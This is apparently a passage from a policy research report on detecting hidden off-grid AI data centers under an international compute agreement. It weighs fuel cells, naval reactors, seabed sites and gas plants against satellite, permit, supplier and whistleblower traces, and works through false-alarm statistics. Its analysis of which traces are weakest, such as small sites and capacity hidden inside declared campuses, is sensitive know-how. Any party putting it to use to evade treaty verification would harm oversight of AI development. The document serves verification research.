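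Google plans to install 900 MW of fuel cells from Bloom in Wyoming, enough for nine reference sites, alongside more than 1 GW of gas turbines. Fuel cells are much easier than turbines to trace through their supplier. Among the firm fuel-cell orders for AI data centers that Holbrook and colleagues track, Bloom has 3.8 GW, about 99 percent of the total, and FuelCell Energy has 0.03 GW. Bloom also does most of the installation and maintenance, so its staff know where the equipment is. An inspector with access to Bloom's records could find almost all of these sites.

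That advantage depends on the country. Doosan in South Korea and Weichai in China also make solid-oxide cells, so either government could buy from a domestic manufacturer. A hidden site would also need supercapacitors, which store energy and release it in short bursts, to cover sudden jumps in the computers' demand while the fuel cells catch up. Holbrook and colleagues estimate about two megawatts of supercapacitors for every three of fuel cells. A 100 MW site would therefore need about 67 MW, more than the 58 MW they give as the existing precedent, so for now an order that size might also attract attention.

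### Naval reactors

Scher and Thiergart cite reactors as one reason not to rely on power use to find hidden data centers. They note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They consider a training run spread over many small sites, each with 5,000 H100 chips that together draw about 6 MW. Secretly supplying hundreds of megawatts for such a run would not be trivial, they write, but "it seems feasible." They discuss the idea only briefly. Because reactors leave traces of their own, it is more convincing for some countries than for others.

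A reactor removes the need for frequent fuel deliveries. Generating 100 MW of electricity takes about 330 MW of heat, and producing that heat uses up roughly 130 kg of uranium-235 a year. A modern naval core can power a submarine for decades, but a data center would exhaust it sooner because it would run the reactor at high power continuously. Much of a naval reactor's power normally turns propellers, so a data center would need larger generators than the vessel carries.

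Nuclear inspections would make a secret reactor risky for most countries. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check it. US naval fuel is highly enriched uranium, and the agency considers 25 kg of uranium-235 in that form potentially enough for a bomb, so a secret core would cause a far bigger crisis than the data center it powered.

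But the treaty does not require the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to open their military fuel to inspectors. Only those five and India, which never signed the treaty, operate nuclear submarines. International inspection is therefore weakest in the countries most able to do what Scher and Thiergart describe, including the United States and China, whose agreement would matter most for AI.

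The remaining 230 MW of heat is harder to hide. If the plant warmed its cooling water by 10°C, it would need about 5.6 cubic meters a second, the flow of a small river. Cooling towers would instead evaporate around 350 tonnes of water an hour and produce visible clouds in cool weather.

Satellites have tracked warm water from reactors before. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite a study that followed the plume from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km. That plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW, though, nearly 60 times the output considered here. For smaller sources, they estimate the rise in water temperature this way:

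ΔT = P ÷ (c × v × w × d)

P is the heat released each second, and c is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of water by one degree, about 4 million joules. The water moves at speed v, and the heat spreads through a width w and a depth d. A release of 230 MW would warm a calm lake by about 3.7°C if the water moved at 5 millimeters a second and the heat spread over a width of 300 meters and a depth of 10. The same release would warm a coastal current of 0.17 meters a second by about 0.3°C, with a width of 100 meters and the same depth, and natural variation could hide that rise. A satellite could plausibly detect a reactor on a lake but might miss one on an open coast.

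A reactor also needs shift operators, radiation specialists and guards, probably well over a hundred people, any of whom could reveal the site. None of this would look odd at a naval base, which already has trained crews, guards and plenty of water. A searcher would probably do better to check such bases for new computer halls than to look for new reactors.

Russia's floating power station *Akademik Lomonosov* has powered the Arctic port of Pevek since 2019, using two ship-type reactors with a combined output of 70 MW. The project was public, so it shows that the engineering works but not that a government could keep such a plant secret. Newkirk and colleagues cite an earlier study which concluded that commercial suppliers of small reactors and advanced geothermal plants would probably not be ready to meet near-term AI demand.

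### Hydropower and geothermal power

Hydropower and geothermal plants run steadily enough that a data center might not need the large batteries that solar power requires, but they only work in certain places. With a drop of 50 meters, producing 100 MW takes about 225 cubic meters of water a second, which requires a substantial river and usually a dam. Taking over an existing dam would avoid new construction, but the dam would already be mapped. A searcher could estimate its output from the river's flow and compare that with the electricity delivered to the grid.

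Geothermal plants need heat close enough to the surface to reach by drilling, which is most common in volcanic regions. If a good well supplies about 5 MW, a 100 MW plant needs 20 of them, plus more wells to return the water underground. The drilling sites, steam pipes and cooling towers spread over a wide area. These plants turn about an eighth of the heat they collect into electricity, so a 100 MW plant would give off around 700 MW of waste heat, over three times as much as the reference site's turbines.

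### Data centers on the seabed

Putting computers underwater would hide the data halls and simplify cooling, but the computers would still need power from elsewhere. In their September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues asked whether a country could secretly train a large AI model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They estimate it would need about 150 MW, or 200 MW with newer chips, and expect the power to come from shore through a submarine cable that also carries data. An off-grid site of this kind would therefore need either an offshore wind farm or a power plant on the coast, which would leave the same traces as any other power plant.

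Cables of the required capacity are routine, but nobody has built an underwater data center anywhere near this size. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers on 240 kW off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. A partly submerged site near Shanghai, which gets most of its power from an offshore wind farm, was using 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague and colleagues assume the large version would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, spread over 2 to 9 hectares.

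Once the pods were running, satellites would detect little. Water about 35 meters deep blocks both cameras and radar, and a moderate current would carry off the heat before it noticeably warmed the surface. A floating microphone could pick up the transformers' hum, at 100 or 120 hertz, within about 5 to 20 km. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, and the microphone would probably have to be inside the other country's territorial waters.

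Construction is much easier to watch because few companies can do it. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and Teague and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables this site would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot ships that have switched off their transmitters. The pods are steel pressure vessels similar to submarine hulls. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, mostly in large shipyards that satellites can monitor for unusual production.

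Repairs would give searchers more chances. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would cause about 47 interruptions a day. Many of these would not need a technician, but some common faults require someone to unplug and clean a connector by hand. The owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep bringing pods to the surface, which takes ships and cranes.

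Watching ships and shipyards could miss an underwater data center. A country could have laid its cable before the agreement began, or during ordinary commercial work such as wind-farm construction. If underwater data centers became a normal business, more factories would make the pods and an extra order would stand out less. Teague and colleagues still consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can walk to a broken machine and deliveries arrive by truck.

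## A hidden site tested against all the traces

A data center in an ordinary-looking industrial building is harder to find than one in a pod on the seabed. In this example, an owner builds the 100 MW reference site in such a building after an agreement has made data centers of that size reportable. A branch from a gas transmission line feeds turbines beside the building, and the owner has never asked a utility for a connection. The site would cost about $3 billion at the typical price of $30 billion per gigawatt given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Nobody has publicly tested a search for a site like this, so the only way to judge how likely a search is to succeed is to combine the results of the separate cases.

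### The traces side by side

In the table, "good" means that a searcher using the trace would probably notice the site or confirm what it does. "Fair" means that the searcher would need good conditions or some luck, and "weak" means that the site would be hard to tell from ordinary ones. These ratings are judgments based on the cases, and nobody has measured the probabilities. For sharp photographs, thermal images, and plumes of carbon dioxide (CO2) and methane, the ratings assume that someone has already aimed the satellite at the site.

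| Trace | What it can reveal | Whose cooperation it needs | When it appears | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility records | Nothing, if the owner never asked for power | Utility | Never | none | none | none |
| Air permits | Existence, size, sometimes the link to computing | Host government | Months before operation, if the owner applies | fair | good | good |
| Pipeline filings and flow data | Existence, size, operation, sometimes the link to computing | Pipeline company or host government | Filings months before operation, flows from the first day | weak | good | good |
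| Truck deliveries, if there is no pipeline | Existence, operation, rough size | Fuel supplier or host government | From the first day | weak | good | good |
| Turbine and engine records | Size, sometimes the buyer | Makers, rental companies and repair shops | Weeks to years before operation | weak | weak from public information, fair with company records | good |
| Sharp photographs | Existence, size, cooling equipment that suggests computing | None | During construction | fair | good | good |
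| Thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels | Operation | None | First clear image after startup | good | good | good |
| Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) | Existence, operation | None | Months after startup | none | weak, or none with catalysts | fair, or none with catalysts |
| CO2 plume | Existence, operation, rough size | None | First clear image after startup | none | fair | good |
| Methane plume, piston engines only | Existence, operation | None | First clear image after startup | none | good | good |
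| Workers, suppliers and neighbors | All of these, including the link to computing | None, though the host can obstruct them | During construction | weak | fair | good |

At 10 MW, only the thermal image rates "good", because a single turbine's stack is as hot as each stack in a row of seven, but someone would have to know where to look. At 100 MW, several traces rate "good", and at 1 GW an owner would have to suppress nearly every trace to stay hidden. Few of the traces show that the power plant serves computing. That evidence has to come from records, photographs of the cooling equipment, or people.

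In the real cases, the traces appeared in different orders. At GW Ranch in Texas, the air permit application came about a year before anyone cleared the land, but at Southaven and Vineland the generators arrived without a permit. Searching permit records would therefore have worked well for GW Ranch but poorly for the other two sites.

In all three cases, outsiders mostly used one source to learn where a site was and another to see what was there. The clearest exception is that Qiang and colleagues found Southaven from its NO2 alone, but by then the plant had grown past a gigawatt and included many turbines without catalysts. The cases therefore provide much stronger evidence about checking a suspected site than about discovering one.

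An owner who avoids one trace often strengthens another. Burning diesel leaves no pipeline record but requires tanker deliveries and emits more NO2. Piston engines are harder than turbines to track through their manufacturers, but they release methane. Such a switch can still make the site harder to find, especially at 10 MW, where the new trace may also be weak.

### A company acting alone and a government hiding its own site

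If a company hid the site from a government that was keeping to the agreement, inspectors could ask for all the records in the table. The pipeline company would know of a customer taking 24,000 dekatherms of gas a day, and the inspectors would have to find out what that customer did with it. The owner could claim to run a factory, but would struggle to explain why no product ever left the building. At 100 MW, inspectors would probably catch such a company if they actually used the records. Vineland is a reason for caution, because inspectors had visited the address months before they found the generators.

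If the government itself were hiding the site, it could withhold the permits, pipeline data and fuel records. Wasil and colleagues distinguish methods that need the suspected country's permission, such as inspections, from "national technical means", which other countries can use without it. The methods in the table that don't need permission include all the satellite methods, the records of foreign companies that supplied the generators, and information from insiders willing to talk.

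Aircraft would be much less useful in that situation. Much of the best evidence on which turbines were running at Southaven came from planes and drones, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can deny access to its airspace. Ground sensors could pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, even at an underground site. However, someone would have to place them nearby, so they could help confirm a suspicion but couldn't be used to search a country. The owner could also dampen the vibrations.

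The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company statements are not enough on their own. An independent check matters more when the host government is suspected of hiding the site.

Which traces remain also depends on when the site was built. At the sites Epoch AI tracked, builders took or expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. That would give searchers many chances to notice the construction, though a 100 MW site could go up faster. But if a turbine hall was finished or a submarine cable laid before an agreement began, searchers would have no new construction of either to observe.

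Older sites may be the main problem. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracked all new chips, inspectors would only need to search for hidden capacity that existed when the agreement began. They would have to look for signs of its construction in archived satellite images. Without such signs, inspectors facing an uncooperative government would depend on signs of operation. For a 100 MW gas turbine plant, the best signs of operation come from satellites that someone has to aim at the site.

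### Checking the published assessments

Koopmanschap and Barten write that concealment is "relatively straightforward at any scale" because an owner can generate power off the grid. The remark comes from a passage about finding data centers through utility records, and it is correct for that method, as the first row of the table shows. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine the fuel, heat or exhaust of the generators that replace the utility, so the remark is weak evidence that an off-grid site would be easy to hide from other methods.

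They are more cautious about the overall problem. They expect that searchers could find most facilities of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) if the owners were not trying to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they say the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They base this mainly on cooling equipment and on Clymer's small test of satellite images.

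The table supports the upper end of that range better than the lower end. A 100 MW site with its own gas plant has several strong traces besides its cooling equipment, although a government could seal many of the records. At 10 MW, the generators add little evidence, because one turbine or a few piston engines and their fuel would look ordinary in many industrial areas. Going off-grid at that size removes the utility's record and creates nothing as easy to search. That record was not strong evidence anyway, because many mines, factories and hospitals also use power steadily, as Koopmanschap and Barten note.

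They also calculate a rough upper limit from the number of AI chips. Epoch AI had identified the corporate owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced as well, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would need about 1,000 MW if each is equivalent to one H100. The table suggests that a single 1,000 MW site would be very hard to hide, so the practical limit for one site is probably well below that. An owner with a million chips could still divide them among many sites.

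Scher and Thiergart worry about that kind of division. A state with 100,000 H100s would need 20 of the 6 MW clusters they describe. They expect improvements in distributed training, in which separate data centers work on the same model, to make this practical. They argue that a 30 percent increase in cost would be well within a state's budget. They also think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster.

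Little in the table contradicts this for a 6 MW site, which would need only one or two diesel tankers a day. But the owner would have to keep all 20 sites hidden. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of being found in a year, searchers would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one might not reveal the other 19, but its suppliers, staff and network connections would give searchers leads.

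Sites of the sizes in the table will also do more computing as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could do the work of today's 100 MW site in about five years. Enforcing an agreement that limited computing power would then require finding 10 MW sites, and most of these traces are weak at that size.

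Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more optimistic about combining methods. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices attached to the chips, one recording network traffic and the other measuring things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They argue that any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, although much of the technology has not been built or tested.

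Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information and suppliers' records as supplements to the six, because an owner could get around them even if they worked well. They still think such methods help, since avoiding one may expose the owner to another. For example, an owner who built underwater to avoid satellites might need specialist contractors, whose employees could report the site.

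Self-generation similarly requires the owner to involve more people, to supply the turbines, connect the gas and carry out major repairs. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers. If 300 people knew about a hidden site and each had an independent 0.2 percent chance of reporting it in a year, there would be a 45 percent chance of at least one report.

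However, a government that watched all 300 closely could lower all those chances at once. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed to develop it. This would shrink the research staff sooner than the maintenance crew, so the power plant's workers would have some value as potential witnesses. It is uncertain whether that is enough, because nobody knows how often people would report a secret AI project.

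Baker and colleagues reason that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of being caught. Excellent monitoring at declared data centers would therefore encourage a determined owner to build a hidden one, and strong detection at 100 MW would encourage building at 10 MW.

### Why the chances cannot simply be multiplied

Wasil and colleagues compare a set of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If five independent traces each have a 30 percent chance of revealing the hidden site, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

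Suppose the five traces are air permits, pipeline data, turbine records, sharp photographs and CO2 images. If the host government seals the permits and pipeline data and buys the turbines from a domestic factory, the first three disappear together. The chance that at least one of the remaining two reveals the site is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent.

Even the photographs and CO2 images may not be independent. CO2 satellites with enough resolution cover little ground, so analysts might aim them only at places that looked suspicious in photographs. CO2 images could then only confirm sites already found in photographs, and the chance of discovery would fall to 30 percent.

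Weather creates a smaller dependence between the methods, since the same clouds block photographs, thermal images and gas measurements. Repeated attempts help with clouds, which eventually clear, but not with a site that looks like a factory in every image. Ten photographs of such a site therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent tests.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power monitoring as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. That is a good reason to combine them at a site on the grid. Power monitoring cannot detect an off-grid site, however closely the utility cooperates. Gas data could be used instead, but the host government may control those too.

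Dependence between traces can also help inspectors. A fuel-burning plant without a pipeline must get its fuel from trucks, trains or nearby wells. Records of pipeline gas and truck deliveries might each have only a modest chance of revealing a plant chosen at random. But if inspectors can rule out a pipeline at a particular site, a plant there is much more likely to rely on deliveries, so they know what to look for. This helps most with a site that someone already suspects.

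Teague and colleagues argue that a state that rejected underwater monitoring would attract suspicion, and so might one that suddenly stopped publishing its gas flows. But governments also have ordinary reasons for secrecy. Scher and Thiergart mention data centers that run classified networks, which a country might refuse to open to inspectors even if it was keeping to the agreement. A new restriction around one industrial area would therefore be more suspicious than a general policy of keeping energy data secret.

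### False alarms

A search also has to avoid flagging too many innocent sites. Suppose a country has 2,000 industrial sites that could plausibly be the hidden data center, and exactly one is. Suppose also that a test has an 80 percent chance of flagging the hidden site and a 2 percent chance of flagging each of the others.

The test would flag about 40 sites that are not hidden data centers (2 percent of 1,999) and would have an 80 percent chance of flagging the one that is. A flagged site would therefore have about a 1 in 50 chance (0.8 ÷ 40.8) of being the real one, up from 1 in 2,000 before the test, but most leads would still be false.

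A second test with the same error rates can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. On average, both tests would flag only 0.8 innocent sites, and there would be a 64 percent chance that both flag the hidden site. A site flagged by both would then have about a 44 percent chance of being the hidden one.

| Rule for flagging a site | Chance of flagging the hidden site | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one |
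|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 40 | 2% |
| Both of two independent tests | 64% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Either of two independent tests | 96% | 79 | 1% |
| Both tests, with a quarter of the first test's false alarms repeated | 64% | 10 | 6% |

Requiring both tests (second row) saves a great deal of work but misses the hidden site more than a third of the time. Accepting either test (third row) rarely misses it but produces 79 false alarms.

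The last row is probably closer to a real search. A bitcoin mine with its own gas turbines would have hot stacks, a CO2 plume, steady fuel use and rows of chillers. If it produced a false positive on one test, it would probably produce one on the next, because each test would correctly detect something that bitcoin mines and AI data centers share. A useful second test has to detect something that bitcoin mines lack, such as purchases of AI chips or the regular power pattern of a training run. Detecting these usually requires records or access to the site.

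Showing that a building is a data center would not establish whether it runs AI or for whom. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it, because AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret agreements.

The NO2 search over the United States is rare evidence of how often a real method raises false alarms. Qiang and colleagues searched 227,072 grid cells, and none ranked above Southaven in August and September. A false-alarm rate of 2 percent would have produced about 4,500 false leads. The result suggests that a gigawatt-scale plant with few pollution controls can stand out even in a very large search.

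That result doesn't carry over to smaller plants. In one comparison with 15 other cities from April to July, Southaven's NO2 increase was 5.6 times the largest change in any of them. The group estimated Southaven's emissions at 216 kg of NOx an hour, so a plant emitting about 39 kg an hour would have produced an increase no larger than that change. The reference site would emit close to that amount, 42 kg an hour, with ordinary low-NOx burners. With catalysts, its effect would be indistinguishable from ordinary changes.

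Qiang and colleagues also compared Southaven with 80 places that had no documented changes to their power plants, and Southaven ranked first. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 81, or 1.2 percent, the strongest result a comparison of that size can give. At a 1.2 percent false-alarm rate, a search of 2,000 candidates would still wrongly flag about 25 sites. Testing whether a method is good enough for a national search therefore requires far more comparison sites than confirming one known plant does.

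Sharp satellite images of all 41 flagged sites, 40 of them false leads, would cost about $15,000, assuming 25 square kilometers per site and the lowest price of about $15 per square kilometer. On-site inspections are scarcer. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START nuclear treaty provided for 18 a year. At that rate, visiting all 41 sites would take more than two years, long enough for the hidden site's owner to complete many training runs.

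Inspectors could start by asking for clarification rather than visiting. Baker and colleagues suggest this as the first step, followed by a focused investigation and then, if necessary, more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in the use of the computers. Factory owners could clear up many false alarms by showing sales records and explaining their gas bills. This works only if the government will answer questions, and a false answer would take longer to expose.

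### Lawful sites as cover and as training data

A hidden data center could blend in among lawful ones that have their own power plants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power will make off-grid generation seem normal. In Texas, a gas plant beside a large windowless building would once have prompted questions but may soon be routine.

A hidden site has less cover on the ground than published plans suggest, because some of the planned plants haven't been built. Fermi America's Project Matador, for example, stood idle because the company had not signed a tenant, according to Cleanview. An unbuilt plant can't disguise a real one in a satellite image, though it can add to the permit applications that a searcher has to read.

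Lawful sites provide much less cover if inspectors have a good list of them. Suppose a country has 100 lawful sites, and each triggers the same alarm as the hidden one. An agreement would require owners to declare their sites, so inspectors could match 100 of the alarms to declarations, leaving only the hidden site's alarm unexplained. Without a reliable list, they would have to investigate all 101.

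The known sites also give searchers examples to learn from. Epoch AI's catalog gives developers of detection programs images of sites whose purpose and approximate size they already know. If a program found all 100 data centers in a test, its true miss rate would probably be no higher than 3 percent, a much tighter limit than a perfect score on 30 sites could give.

They would also need many examples of buildings that are not data centers. SatVu plans to use its thermal images to monitor steel and cement works, according to DataCentreNews UK. A library of such images could help analysts learn how a factory's heat changes over a day or a week, so they don't mistake it for a data center running at a steady load.

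Nearly all of these examples come from owners who had little reason to hide, so a program trained on rows of turbines beside large white halls might miss the same equipment under a factory roof. Wasil and colleagues call for exercises in which one team plans how to hide a data center and another tries to detect it. Organizers could make such exercises more realistic by using known, lawful sites. They could remove a site from the analysts' maps and records, give the analysts images of the whole region, and count the false leads they follow before finding it.

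A hidden site can blend in only with lawful sites nearby, but analysts can train a program on images from one country and use it to search another. For example, they could use a program trained on images from Texas to search a country that has no lawful data centers generating their own power. The program might do worse if the country used different turbines or building designs, but the chillers, exhaust stacks and fuel supply would serve the same purposes.

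The best place to hide computing may be inside a lawful site. If an owner declared 900 MW of computing at a 1,000 MW campus and hid the other 100 MW, the site would have only about 11 percent more turbines and chillers than its declaration implied. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment can easily be wrong by more than that, and a plume measurement would be even less precise, so satellites would be almost useless for finding the hidden part.

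Such a site would have an address, a declared owner and, under most proposed agreements, inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building's design for hidden computer rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors check a plant's layout. Inspectors could also compare the metered output of the generators with the power used by the declared computers and their cooling. Someone with access to both meters would easily notice a 100 MW gap, which no satellite could measure.
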